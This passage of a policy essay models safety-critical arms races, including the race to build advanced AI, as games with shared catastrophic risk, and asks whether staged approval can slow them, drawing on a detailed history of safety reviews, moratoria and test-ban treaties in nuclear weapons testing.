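# Safety-critical arms races and whether staged approval can slow them

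## Races in which one failure harms everyone

A safety-critical race is a contest to reach a capability first in which the racers face a shared hazard, meaning the risk of a failure that harms all of them, whoever causes it. The racers may be states, companies or laboratories. Such races have arisen over nuclear weapons, military and civilian biology, vaccines and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have often responded by requiring developers to stop at set points and produce evidence of safety before continuing. Whether this slows a race depends on what a racer gains by hurrying, what the reviewer demands, and how much of the work outsiders can see.

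Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, distinguish stockpiling existing arms, which mainly risks war and wasted money, from racing to develop a new technology, where the work itself can cause a disaster. They expect such disasters to be much less likely than war but possibly much larger. States also have more control over this risk, since they can lower it by working more slowly. But this weakens their position in the race, because effort that goes into safety does not go into winning.

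A single race can carry both the dangers of rivalry and the danger of an accident that harms everyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list two risks familiar from past arms races, falling behind a rival and triggering a war, and add a third that they consider new, humanity's loss of control over AI. Loss of control over AI may be new, but the wartime atomic bomb project and the Soviet biological weapons programme, both of which Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, already carried the risk of an accident that would harm people outside the developer's country.

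### How one failure reaches every party

The most obvious way one failure can harm everyone is physically. A pathogen that escapes from one laboratory can infect people everywhere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably began with such an escape. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise treat uncontrolled superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every domain) as a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival.

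Even a much smaller accident can lead the public to withdraw its support for a whole field. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) raises the possibility that hasty AI development causes minor accidents, and that the backlash then stalls progress and shrinks the advantage of being first. The paper's main model leaves out this effect. Such a backlash would harm careful developers as well as the careless one, but the risk of it would also give a purely selfish developer some reason to go slowly.

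The remaining route is a hostile reaction that starts a conflict, which requires no technical accident. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence promised its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because leaders may dismiss the threat as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack by either hard to imagine. They still think a state might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively.

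### Dilemma or coordination problem

A simple game shows why a shared hazard alone does not produce restraint. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each fast developer also has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. The table gives one developer's expected winnings.

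| Own choice | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, any *p* | 50 | 0 |
| Fast, *p* = 0.2 | 80 | 32 |
| Fast, *p* = 0.6 | 40 | 8 |

If *p* = 0.2, a lone fast developer wins unless there is a disaster, so it expects 80. If both are fast, the probability of avoiding disaster is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each expects half of 64, or 32. A developer therefore does better by being fast whether its rival is careful (80 against 50) or fast (32 against 0). The race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers choose to be fast and expect 32 each, although each would expect 50 if both were careful.

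With *p* = 0.6, a fast developer facing a careful rival expects only 40, less than the 50 it would expect if both were careful. Mutual care is now stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual haste is stable too, because a developer that switched to care alone would get nothing instead of 8. The parties have a coordination problem. Both prefer mutual care, and each will be careful if it trusts the other to be. The threshold between the two situations is *p* = 0.5.

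The two problems call for different policies. In the dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because a developer who is certain that its rival is careful still gains 30 by hurrying, so the payoffs have to change. In the coordination problem, even quite weak reassurance can be enough. With *p* = 0.6, care is the better choice once the chance that the rival is careful exceeds four in nine, or about 44 percent. With *p* = 0.9, that threshold falls to about 1 percent. Katzke and Futerman rely on this property when they argue that verification of an AI agreement could work even if it were far from perfect.

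Abraham and colleagues model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks. Let *A* be the value of arriving first, *B* the value of arriving second, *x* the chance that a careful country beats a fast one, and *c* the harm that both suffer if either hurries. The race is a dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination problem when it is smaller. If *A* is 100 and *B* and *x* are close to zero, the expression is about 50, the same dividing line as in the table. Nobody has measured *c*, so the model cannot show whether the real AI race is a dilemma or a coordination problem.

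Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a coordination problem, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, anyone who believes that superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race must also believe that building it in a race would be extremely dangerous. Yet they describe how a state that accepts the danger might still go ahead. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it otherwise. If it considers the rival's success as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence because that seems the smaller risk.

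So far, a disaster has meant only that the players lose the prize, but suppose it also harms each of them separately. At *p* = 0.2, a player no longer gains by rushing against a careful rival once that harm exceeds 150, or against a fast rival once it exceeds 200. Above 200, mutual care is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues find the same progression in a richer model, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They name the regions Preemption (both race), Trust (the coordination problem) and Harmony (both pause). For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that Preemption gives way to Trust when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and Trust to Harmony when it is about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing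 is worth less when its success is less certain. Unequal states can also fall into a fourth region, Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

### Adding up risk over time

In the game, all the danger comes at a single moment, whereas real development exposes people to danger month after month. The useful measure of this continuing danger is the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of at least one disaster in that period is 1 − exp(−*H*).

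The simplest case in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) is a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which gives *H* = 0.12 and a disaster probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The gap between *H* and the probability widens as risk accumulates. In Gan's main scenario of unrestrained AI development, *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. That figure is an input to the scenario, not an estimate of the real danger.

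Cumulative hazards add, so they are easier to work with than probabilities. A developer with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster contributes an *H* of about 0.22. Two such developers contribute about 0.45, which the formula converts to a 36 percent chance of losing the prize. This is the figure in the table for when both are fast.

### Approval in stages

Staged approval divides development into steps and forbids each step until a reviewer accepts the evidence from the one before. An approval threshold is the measured level at which a developer needs permission to go further, such as a level of explosive yield, laboratory containment, clinical evidence, computing power or capability. Drug companies rarely cut safety to outpace one another, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to compulsory testing before sale, along with liability, insurance and patients' preference for proven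 products. A drug company can compensate injured patients, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that reached everyone, so safety depends more on the approval rule where the hazard is shared.

Such a rule works by changing the payoffs. Suppose again that *p* = 0.2, and that a reviewer has some chance of stopping each fast developer before any accident, which leaves the prize to a careful rival. Once that chance exceeds three in eight, a lone fast developer expects less than 50, and care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. This assumes that the rule binds every developer. If it binds only one, the other takes the prize. At *p* = 0.6, even a rule that binds only one developer can succeed, because the best reply to a visibly careful rival is to be careful too.

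Much therefore depends on what the reviewer can see, and a developer can conceal two things. Hidden progress is capability that a developer has reached without rivals or regulators knowing. The developer avoids review altogether, because nobody knows to ask for evidence about that capability. Hidden evidence is what a developer knows about the danger of its work but does not report. In this case, the developer applies for permission as usual, and the reviewer decides on incomplete evidence.

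Hidden progress and hidden test results call for different remedies. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need data centres so large that foreign governments could observe them from outside. Such observation can expose hidden progress, but to learn of a worrying test result a regulator needs auditors with access, tests of its own or employees willing to speak. However, Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection close enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets.

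Even temporary concealment can do damage if others learn of an advance too late to respond. The time between the advance and its discovery is the detection lag. In Gan's model of a paused AI race, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower who cheats can catch the halted leader in 12 months at the start but in under six months two years later. A lag that was tolerable when the agreement began may be too long by then. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, likewise find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for longer.

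### What it means to slow a race

Analysts can measure slowing in at least three ways, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another. The first is time gained, the number of months by which a given capability is delayed. The second is how far the frontier goes, meaning the level that the most advanced racer reaches. The third is total exposure to risk, the cumulative hazard from all racers. A six-month review gains six months but may not change how far the frontier eventually goes. A cap on capability stops the frontier but doesn't remove the systems below the cap. Exposure is the closest of the three to what people care about, but it is the hardest to measure because it depends on hazard rates that analysts mostly have to guess.

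The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an eighteen-month climb, so time gained early adds little safety unless developers use it to prepare. Estimates of exposure also have to include rivals. When a follower is racing to catch up, some of the domestic limits Gan tests lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower catches up while both are at a dangerous stage.

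A more basic problem with delay is that existing capability may stay dangerous while everyone waits. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, and step risk, which comes with a particular transition. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to the speed of research. Slower research spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. But it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow, which lowers both risks.

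Whether a pause reduces the total hazard can depend on how dangerous the next step is. Suppose that present systems carry a hazard of 1 percent a month, that the next step carries a one-off hazard of 10 percent, and that the danger ends once the step is complete. Going ahead at once then carries a total hazard of 10 percent. Suppose also that safety learning during a year's pause proceeds at the rate Gan assumes, which cuts every hazard to about 36 percent of its starting level by the end of the year. Pausing then carries a hazard of about 7.5 percent from the wait and 3.6 percent from the step, or about 11 percent in total, which is slightly worse than going ahead at once. If the step's initial hazard is 30 percent, the same pause reduces the total from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

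Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any risky technology exists, stopping technological growth is not safe. They argue that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high, because growth brings protective technologies and makes societies more willing to pay for safety. This is a strong objection to halting all technological growth, but it has less force against a rule that holds back capability while safety research continues because, as Gan notes, they model technology as one-dimensional and study only its speed.

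## Safety reviews inside the American nuclear test programme, 1942 to 1970

Between 1942 and 1970, most of the people who reviewed the dangers of American nuclear tests belonged to the programme that ran them. The first reviewers worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. They expected to wait about two years for enough nuclear material for a bomb, and counted every month of delay after that as a loss to the war effort. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the programme. By then the rival was the Soviet Union, and from 1952 two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, also competed with each other.

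### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He raised the question at a small meeting in Berkeley with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but the heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and could spread the reaction through all of the air. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer then travelled to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. The two men concluded that they needed experiments to confirm that no such reaction could start.

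Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, reached a more confident answer by calculation. In a 1991 interview, transcribed in the journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon convincing Teller and Oppenheimer. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". He gave both accounts decades later, when the outcome was known. When he made the calculation, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his answer rested on theory.

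The odds of disaster that people still quote come from Compton. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing him, that he had approved the bomb test because the calculated chance of disaster was low enough. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, while other accounts of the interview give three in a million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the risk.

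Scientists made several calculations of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before Trinity, the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945. Besides Bethe's estimate, the physicist Emil Konopinski studied the question at Los Alamos, and he and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943. The early work assumed that nitrogen fused as easily as theory allowed. Even on that assumption, air at about 35 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then planned, would have lost energy 60 times faster than fusion supplied it. The best-known analysis, a report called LA-602 by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, so it cannot have been the basis for clearing the Trinity test. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

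LA-602 compares two flows of energy in a patch of very hot air. Fusing nitrogen nuclei throw out fast fragments, which heat the air around them and can cause more fusion. But the fragments also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The "safety factor" is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. If it stays above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

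Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements to rely on, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they touched, and each reaction released as much energy as the most productive one they thought plausible. On these assumptions the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. This margin was thin, but they calculated that only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could produce such temperatures. Radiation would also carry energy away from the electrons faster in a fireball that large, adding to the margin. According to Wiescher and Langanke, real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

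The three physicists still wrote that some less simple form of burning remained a distant possibility, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking, they called further work "highly desirable". In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse, and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted in 1942 therefore came years after the test, and they confirmed the decision to go ahead.

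Before an underwater test in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, warned Bethe that the argument for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He was less afraid of the explosion than of how the public would react if it learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence. He thought the reaction might destroy the freedom of science in general. His concern was an early version of the worry that one developer's carelessness can discredit a whole field.

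### Castle Bravo

Physicists could use basic theory to put an upper limit on the danger of ignition, but fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud after an explosion, was much harder to predict. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, an experimental hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and the actual yield at 15, which made it the largest American test. In their official history, *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report that the fallout overexposed about 665 islanders and forced the evacuation of three atolls. It also reached American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

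Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject what was for decades the usual explanation for the high yield, that the designers had overlooked how much energy one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute. They agree that scientists had hardly studied the reaction before the test, but modern calculations at Los Alamos, which Livermore checked independently, show that it added little to the yield. They suspect some other fault in the original calculations. The true cause may never be known, because weapons development was moving so quickly that few documents explain how the scientists resolved the discrepancy.

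The yield was also less of a surprise than the predicted figure suggests. The military and civilian task force in charge of the test had asked the designers for the highest possible yield as well as the most likely one. The designers' answer, sent on 18 February, allowed for 15 megatons. The task force used the maximum to plan precautions for people and the most likely yield to plan precautions for equipment. William Ogle, who led the task force's scientists, assumed an even higher maximum when he set safe distances for aircraft.

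Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if the yield had been as predicted. Their best evidence is Union, a 7-megaton test later in the same series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing. They think the critical mistake was in the fallout forecast.

The forecasters had deliberately made that forecast cautious. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout, although past experience suggested 6. They included particles as small as 70 micrometres across instead of stopping at 100, which doubled the area they treated as dangerous. They also widened that area by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10. But they assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column only 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere. They thought anything that rose higher would stay up long enough to become harmless.

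The top of the cloud spread to a width of about 100 miles and dropped large particles quickly. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. The reviewers had asked sensible questions about how big the explosion might be and how far the debris might travel. But they applied their safety margins to numbers in a model whose basic picture of the cloud was wrong, and no reasonable margin on particle size could have corrected that error.

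The mistaken picture came largely from Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which investigators could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. The rest might have been trapped in the stratosphere, but it might also have fallen unnoticed into the ocean. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the stratosphere. Other planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to come down, so they considered this more an academic matter than a safety problem. But they rejected their own weather officer's proposal to give less weight to the rule that high-altitude winds must carry the cloud away from inhabited islands.

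Accounts still differ on whether anyone could have foreseen the result of the Bravo test. Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, an Air Force fallout specialist, wrote afterwards that simply scaling up the results of a small Nevada test would have been enough to stop Bravo. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that Navy scientists had done this months earlier, and that their map showed the inhabited islands to be safe. The map survives, which makes the reply persuasive on that point. But Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and a defence agency and relied mainly on the task force's own records, so their history is not an independent judgement of the whole review.

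The need for data also made the fallout worse. The task force had developed a way to reduce local fallout by exploding bombs on barges in deep water, and it used barges for four of the six tests in the series. But Bravo needed so many instruments that it had to be on land, where the explosion threw up pulverised coral. The series continued after Bravo, with a 13.5-megaton test on 4 May. Scientists hurriedly arranged to sample the open sea for that test, and so properly mapped the fallout from a very large explosion for the first time. The task force cancelled two later tests because earlier results had made them pointless, although the bombs were ready.

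### Safety tests and their weaker approval

Four years later, safety tests exposed a gap in approval. Nuclear weapons contain conventional explosives, which a fire or a crash might set off. A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at a single point gives no significant nuclear yield. The laboratories checked this by deliberately detonating the explosives at one point and measuring the yield.

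On 3 January 1958 General Alfred Starbird, the AEC's director of military application, wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, about these tests. *LASL Monthly Program Reports*, a later researcher's notes on records from the period, summarises the message. The AEC had been announcing that it expected no significant nuclear yield, but some of the tests had produced one. They had not gone through the same approval as full-scale tests. Questions about fallout came from as far away as Los Angeles, and Hollywood complained of spoiled film. Starbird wanted better control of the effects and a better procedure for approval through the White House.

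The old procedure was weak because it sorted tests by their expected result. A laboratory runs a safety test because it is not certain that the yield will be negligible, so expecting a negligible yield is a poor reason for a lighter review. The task force had avoided this mistake at Bravo by protecting people against the highest possible yield. Secrecy also could not keep the failures from outsiders for long, because fallout had drifted well beyond the test site.

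Los Alamos replied on 10 January that past safety tests had improved its predictions. It asked for three vertical holes in Nevada to contain the plutonium from its next tests, and promised that there would be no appreciable fallout off the site. On 22 January the AEC's commissioners approved the year's one-point tests, to be included in the letters seeking the president's authority. By mid-April they had cut the number planned for the autumn from ten to about seven. The notes do not give the reason for the cut, but they show that the agency was now reviewing these tests at its highest level.

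That same spring, the commissioners were willing to change a full-scale test. Teak was a planned explosion at about 250,000 feet above the Pacific, and experts estimated that its flash could damage eyes within 350 miles, where as many as 4,000 islanders lived. Starbird wanted to keep to the schedule because the military needed the data. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, questioned the urgency, since the commissioners had known nothing of the project six months earlier. They favoured moving the test to remote Johnston Island, even though Starbird expected this to take another five or six months, and President Eisenhower approved the move on 7 April. Protecting the rest of the test series was also a motive, and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, agreed that an injury to the islanders would seriously threaten it.

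### Rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore

The records from 1958 also show some of the competition inside the programme. On 8 January Bradbury sent Starbird a long, uneasy letter about the future of Los Alamos. He worried that the laboratory would seem less "enthusiastic" than Livermore if it did not keep up its design and test work. He also feared that it was turning into a factory, and doubted that it would have the "intellectual fortitude" to refuse any proposal.

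This is good evidence that Bradbury felt the rivalry, but it does not show that Los Alamos rushed a particular test or skipped a review. Bradbury also blamed military control and the AEC's attitude. Two weeks later, Strauss complained about the number of tests planned for the summer, some of which Eisenhower had wanted to drop, and attributed it to the Defense Department's demand for more types of weapon. That demand could have put pressure on both laboratories even without a rivalry between them.

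Bradbury wrote that the idea of a moratorium on testing was "not too painful", because a pause would force Los Alamos to take stock and might give its scientists time to think of something new. A moratorium would also have stopped Livermore's tests, so Los Alamos could have slowed down without falling behind. Yet when Starbird asked both laboratories in March about testing more continuously, both were in favour, although Bradbury was somewhat less keen and had little interest in continuous underground tests in Nevada.

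### Baneberry and the review of underground tests

The United States suspended testing from late 1958 until 1961, and after a treaty in 1963 it tested only underground. The main safety question then was whether the ground would contain the radioactive gas, and an AEC panel of experts considered this before each test. On 18 December 1970, Baneberry, a 10-kiloton explosion about 900 feet below the Nevada Test Site, opened a fissure within minutes and sent a radioactive cloud up to roughly 10,000 feet. The fallout contaminated 86 workers at the site. Investigators blamed the unexpectedly wet, clay-rich ground around the explosion. As with Bravo, the reviewers had considered the danger but misunderstood the conditions that determined its size.

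The AEC halted testing for about six months, until June 1971. It replaced the old panel with a Containment Evaluation Panel, which included more experts from outside the weapons laboratories, and required much more information about each site's geology before approving a test. A laboratory now had to show that the ground at the chosen site was suitable, and could no longer rely so heavily on the success of earlier tests elsewhere.

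Testing slowed after Baneberry, but the accident explains only part of the change. By the government's official count, the United States carried out 39 tests in 1970, 24 in 1971 and 27 in 1972. The number had already fallen from 56 in 1968 to 46 in 1969. All 24 of the 1971 tests took place in the six and a half months after the halt, so the pace was high once testing resumed. Stricter review did not end testing. Fehner and Gosling (2006), in *Battlefield of the Cold War*, count 928 tests at the Nevada site between 1951 and 1992, only 120 of them before the end of 1958.

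## Limits on nuclear testing and what was done out of sight

The people who reviewed American tests could delay or move an explosion in Nevada or the Pacific, but they had no say over one in the Soviet Union. From 1958 the nuclear powers tried common rules that would limit every country in the race at once. A moratorium stopped all American, British and Soviet tests from 1958 to 1961. A 1963 treaty allowed tests only underground, one signed in 1974 limited them to 150 kilotons, and a 1996 treaty banned nuclear explosions of any size.

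The American and Russian governments later published lists of their tests, which give the totals below for selected years. Both lists include explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. The American figures leave out joint tests with Britain.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | None |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | Moratorium from 31 October |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | Moratorium |
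| 1960 | 0 | 0 | Moratorium |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | Moratorium until September |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | None |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | Underground only, from October |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | Underground only |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 | Underground only |
| 1975 | 22 | 19 | Underground only |
| 1978 | 19 | 31 | Underground, up to 150 kilotons |
| 1984 | 18 | 27 | Underground, up to 150 kilotons |
| 1990 | 8 | 1 | Underground, up to 150 kilotons |
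| 1993 | 0 | 0 | Each country's own moratorium |

### The rush before the moratorium

Public fear of fallout, which Castle Bravo had greatly increased, created the pressure to halt testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes an American government divided over what it would lose by stopping. Strauss and senior Pentagon officials believed testing kept the United States ahead, while Eisenhower and Dulles thought a moratorium would improve the country's reputation. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping unilaterally, and that summer experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to verify a halt.

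The experts concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The governments never built the network. During the moratorium each side relied on its own instruments, and neither had to admit inspectors.

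Eisenhower's offer gave the weapons laboratories ten weeks' notice of the halt, which was to begin on 31 October. The United States carried out 13 tests in the seven days before that date, and more than twice as many that year as in 1957. The Soviet Union and Britain also tested that autumn, and the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November.

The hurry left the Americans with results they did not understand. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), almost all of the last Nevada series was meant to establish the one-point safety of new weapons. Some designs seemed to pass and others failed. The designers learned why only after the moratorium had begun, when some of the weapons they believed safe were already in production or deployed.

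### Hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos

With no tests to prepare, the designers at Los Alamos went back over the puzzling data. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend critically on where the detonation started. A design that had passed when the detonation started at one point might therefore fail when it started at another. The finding cast doubt on four weapons that had entered service in 1958. The armed forces severely restricted how crews could handle them, and production of some stopped.

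The laboratory could not redesign the weapons with confidence unless it tested them. On 26 August 1959 it proposed hydronuclear experiments, which use a weapon's conventional explosives but far less uranium or plutonium than a nuclear explosion needs. The first firing would contain too little of either material for any nuclear reaction. Each later firing would contain slightly more, until instruments detected a reaction that was multiplying but could not sustain itself. The series would end below an agreed limit on the energy released, and scientists could use the measurements to judge how the full weapon would behave.

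The decision went to the president. Bradbury wrote that his staff had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy", and that Eisenhower understood all its implications. In September John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, reported that Eisenhower had decided to go ahead. In December McCone promised that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Bradbury received final approval in a message dated 31 December, along with a ruling that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

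The ruling rested partly on the experiments' tiny yields and partly on Eisenhower's public statement two days earlier that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments" while it suspended weapons tests. But Thorn and Westervelt acknowledge that nobody had discussed such small, unobservable experiments when the moratorium began, and that no official definition of a nuclear explosion existed. The American government therefore decided by itself, in secret, what a shared limit meant. It prepared an announcement in case it needed one, but few people outside Los Alamos knew of the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, described them in his 1976 memoir.

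The team fired the first experiment on 12 January 1960 and eight more within a month, planning each from the result of the one before. By April it had answered the most urgent questions, and the largest nuclear energy release so far equalled about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all, the early ones 50 to 100 feet underground, and Livermore did fewer, in Nevada. The largest release at Los Alamos, in June 1961, equalled four-tenths of a pound of explosive.

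The experiments confirmed that some of the weapons were unsafe. For one weapon already in service, Los Alamos happened to have tested a safer version at full yield before the moratorium, so it could modify the existing stock. When a bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one of these weapons detonated and scattered plutonium, but without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification. The team also worked out a safe design for another weapon that was about to enter production, but could not check that it would perform, so that weapon had to wait until well after testing resumed in late 1961.

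Thorn and Westervelt, writing for Los Alamos, conclude that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a moratorium. The delayed weapon and the speed with which the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other work support this conclusion. But their account also shows that the moratorium helped. The designers had been testing faster than they could interpret the results, and they found the fault once they had time to study them. In 1958, Bradbury had expected a pause to have this effect.

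### The Soviet return to testing

On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It had announced the decision a day or two before, so only the preparations were secret. The moratorium was a set of voluntary promises that didn't forbid preparations, and at the end of 1959 the United States had declared itself free to resume testing if it gave notice. France had never joined the moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

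The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists at a meeting on 10 July 1961 of the decision to resume testing. Sakharov objected in a note and was overruled. By this account, the decision came at least seven weeks before the first explosion. Kennedy said in a broadcast the following March that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months, which is plausible given that it set off 59 explosions in about nine weeks. The United States, which was much less prepared to resume testing, carried out ten by the end of the year, all underground.

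The size of the series does not prove that the Soviet Union had planned to break the moratorium from the start. In the few months after the July meeting, Sakharov's group built the largest bomb, which exploded on 30 October with a yield of about 50 megatons. A laboratory that kept designing weapons through the moratorium would also have accumulated devices to test, whether or not its government intended to test them. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both under pressure from their armed forces to resume testing, and that Khrushchev did so first.

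Over a slightly longer period, the number of explosions did not fall despite the moratorium. The two countries carried out 210 tests in the four years from 1955 to 1958 and 244 in the next four, although they did no testing for most of the second period. They might have carried out more without the pause, since the numbers had been rising quickly, but the laboratories later did much of the testing that the moratorium had prevented.

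### Testing moves underground in 1963

Negotiators at Geneva repeatedly sought a permanent ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. American officials first wanted about 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear supports the argument that states resist inspection because it exposes military secrets as well as cheating.

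The treaty of August 1963 banned only the nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory: those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Explosions in the air leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, and from October 1963 the United States also used satellites to look for the flash. Underground tests remained legal as long as they spread no debris beyond the testing country's borders.

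The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty, accepted it on condition that the administration met their demands for further testing and better monitoring. The United States then carried out 45 tests in 1964, more than in any year before 1958. The Soviet Union, which had much less experience with underground testing, went from 79 tests in 1962 to nine in 1964 and stayed below 20 a year for the rest of the decade. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere.

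Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success that also helped both superpowers to develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. They cite a 2001 government study that tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The treaty greatly reduced this shared hazard by moving the superpowers' tests underground, but the American programme, at least, hardly slowed.

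### The 150-kiloton limit and the dispute over magnitudes

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to apply from 31 March 1976, and in the first weeks of that year the United States again hurried through several tests above it. After that both countries said they would respect the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty.

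Neither side could measure the other's explosions directly, so each estimated their yields from seismic waves. Seismologists convert the height of the first waves to arrive into a magnitude, *m*, and the magnitude into a yield, *W*, in kilotons. The conversion depends on the site. Commonly used formulas for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and for the American site in Nevada are:

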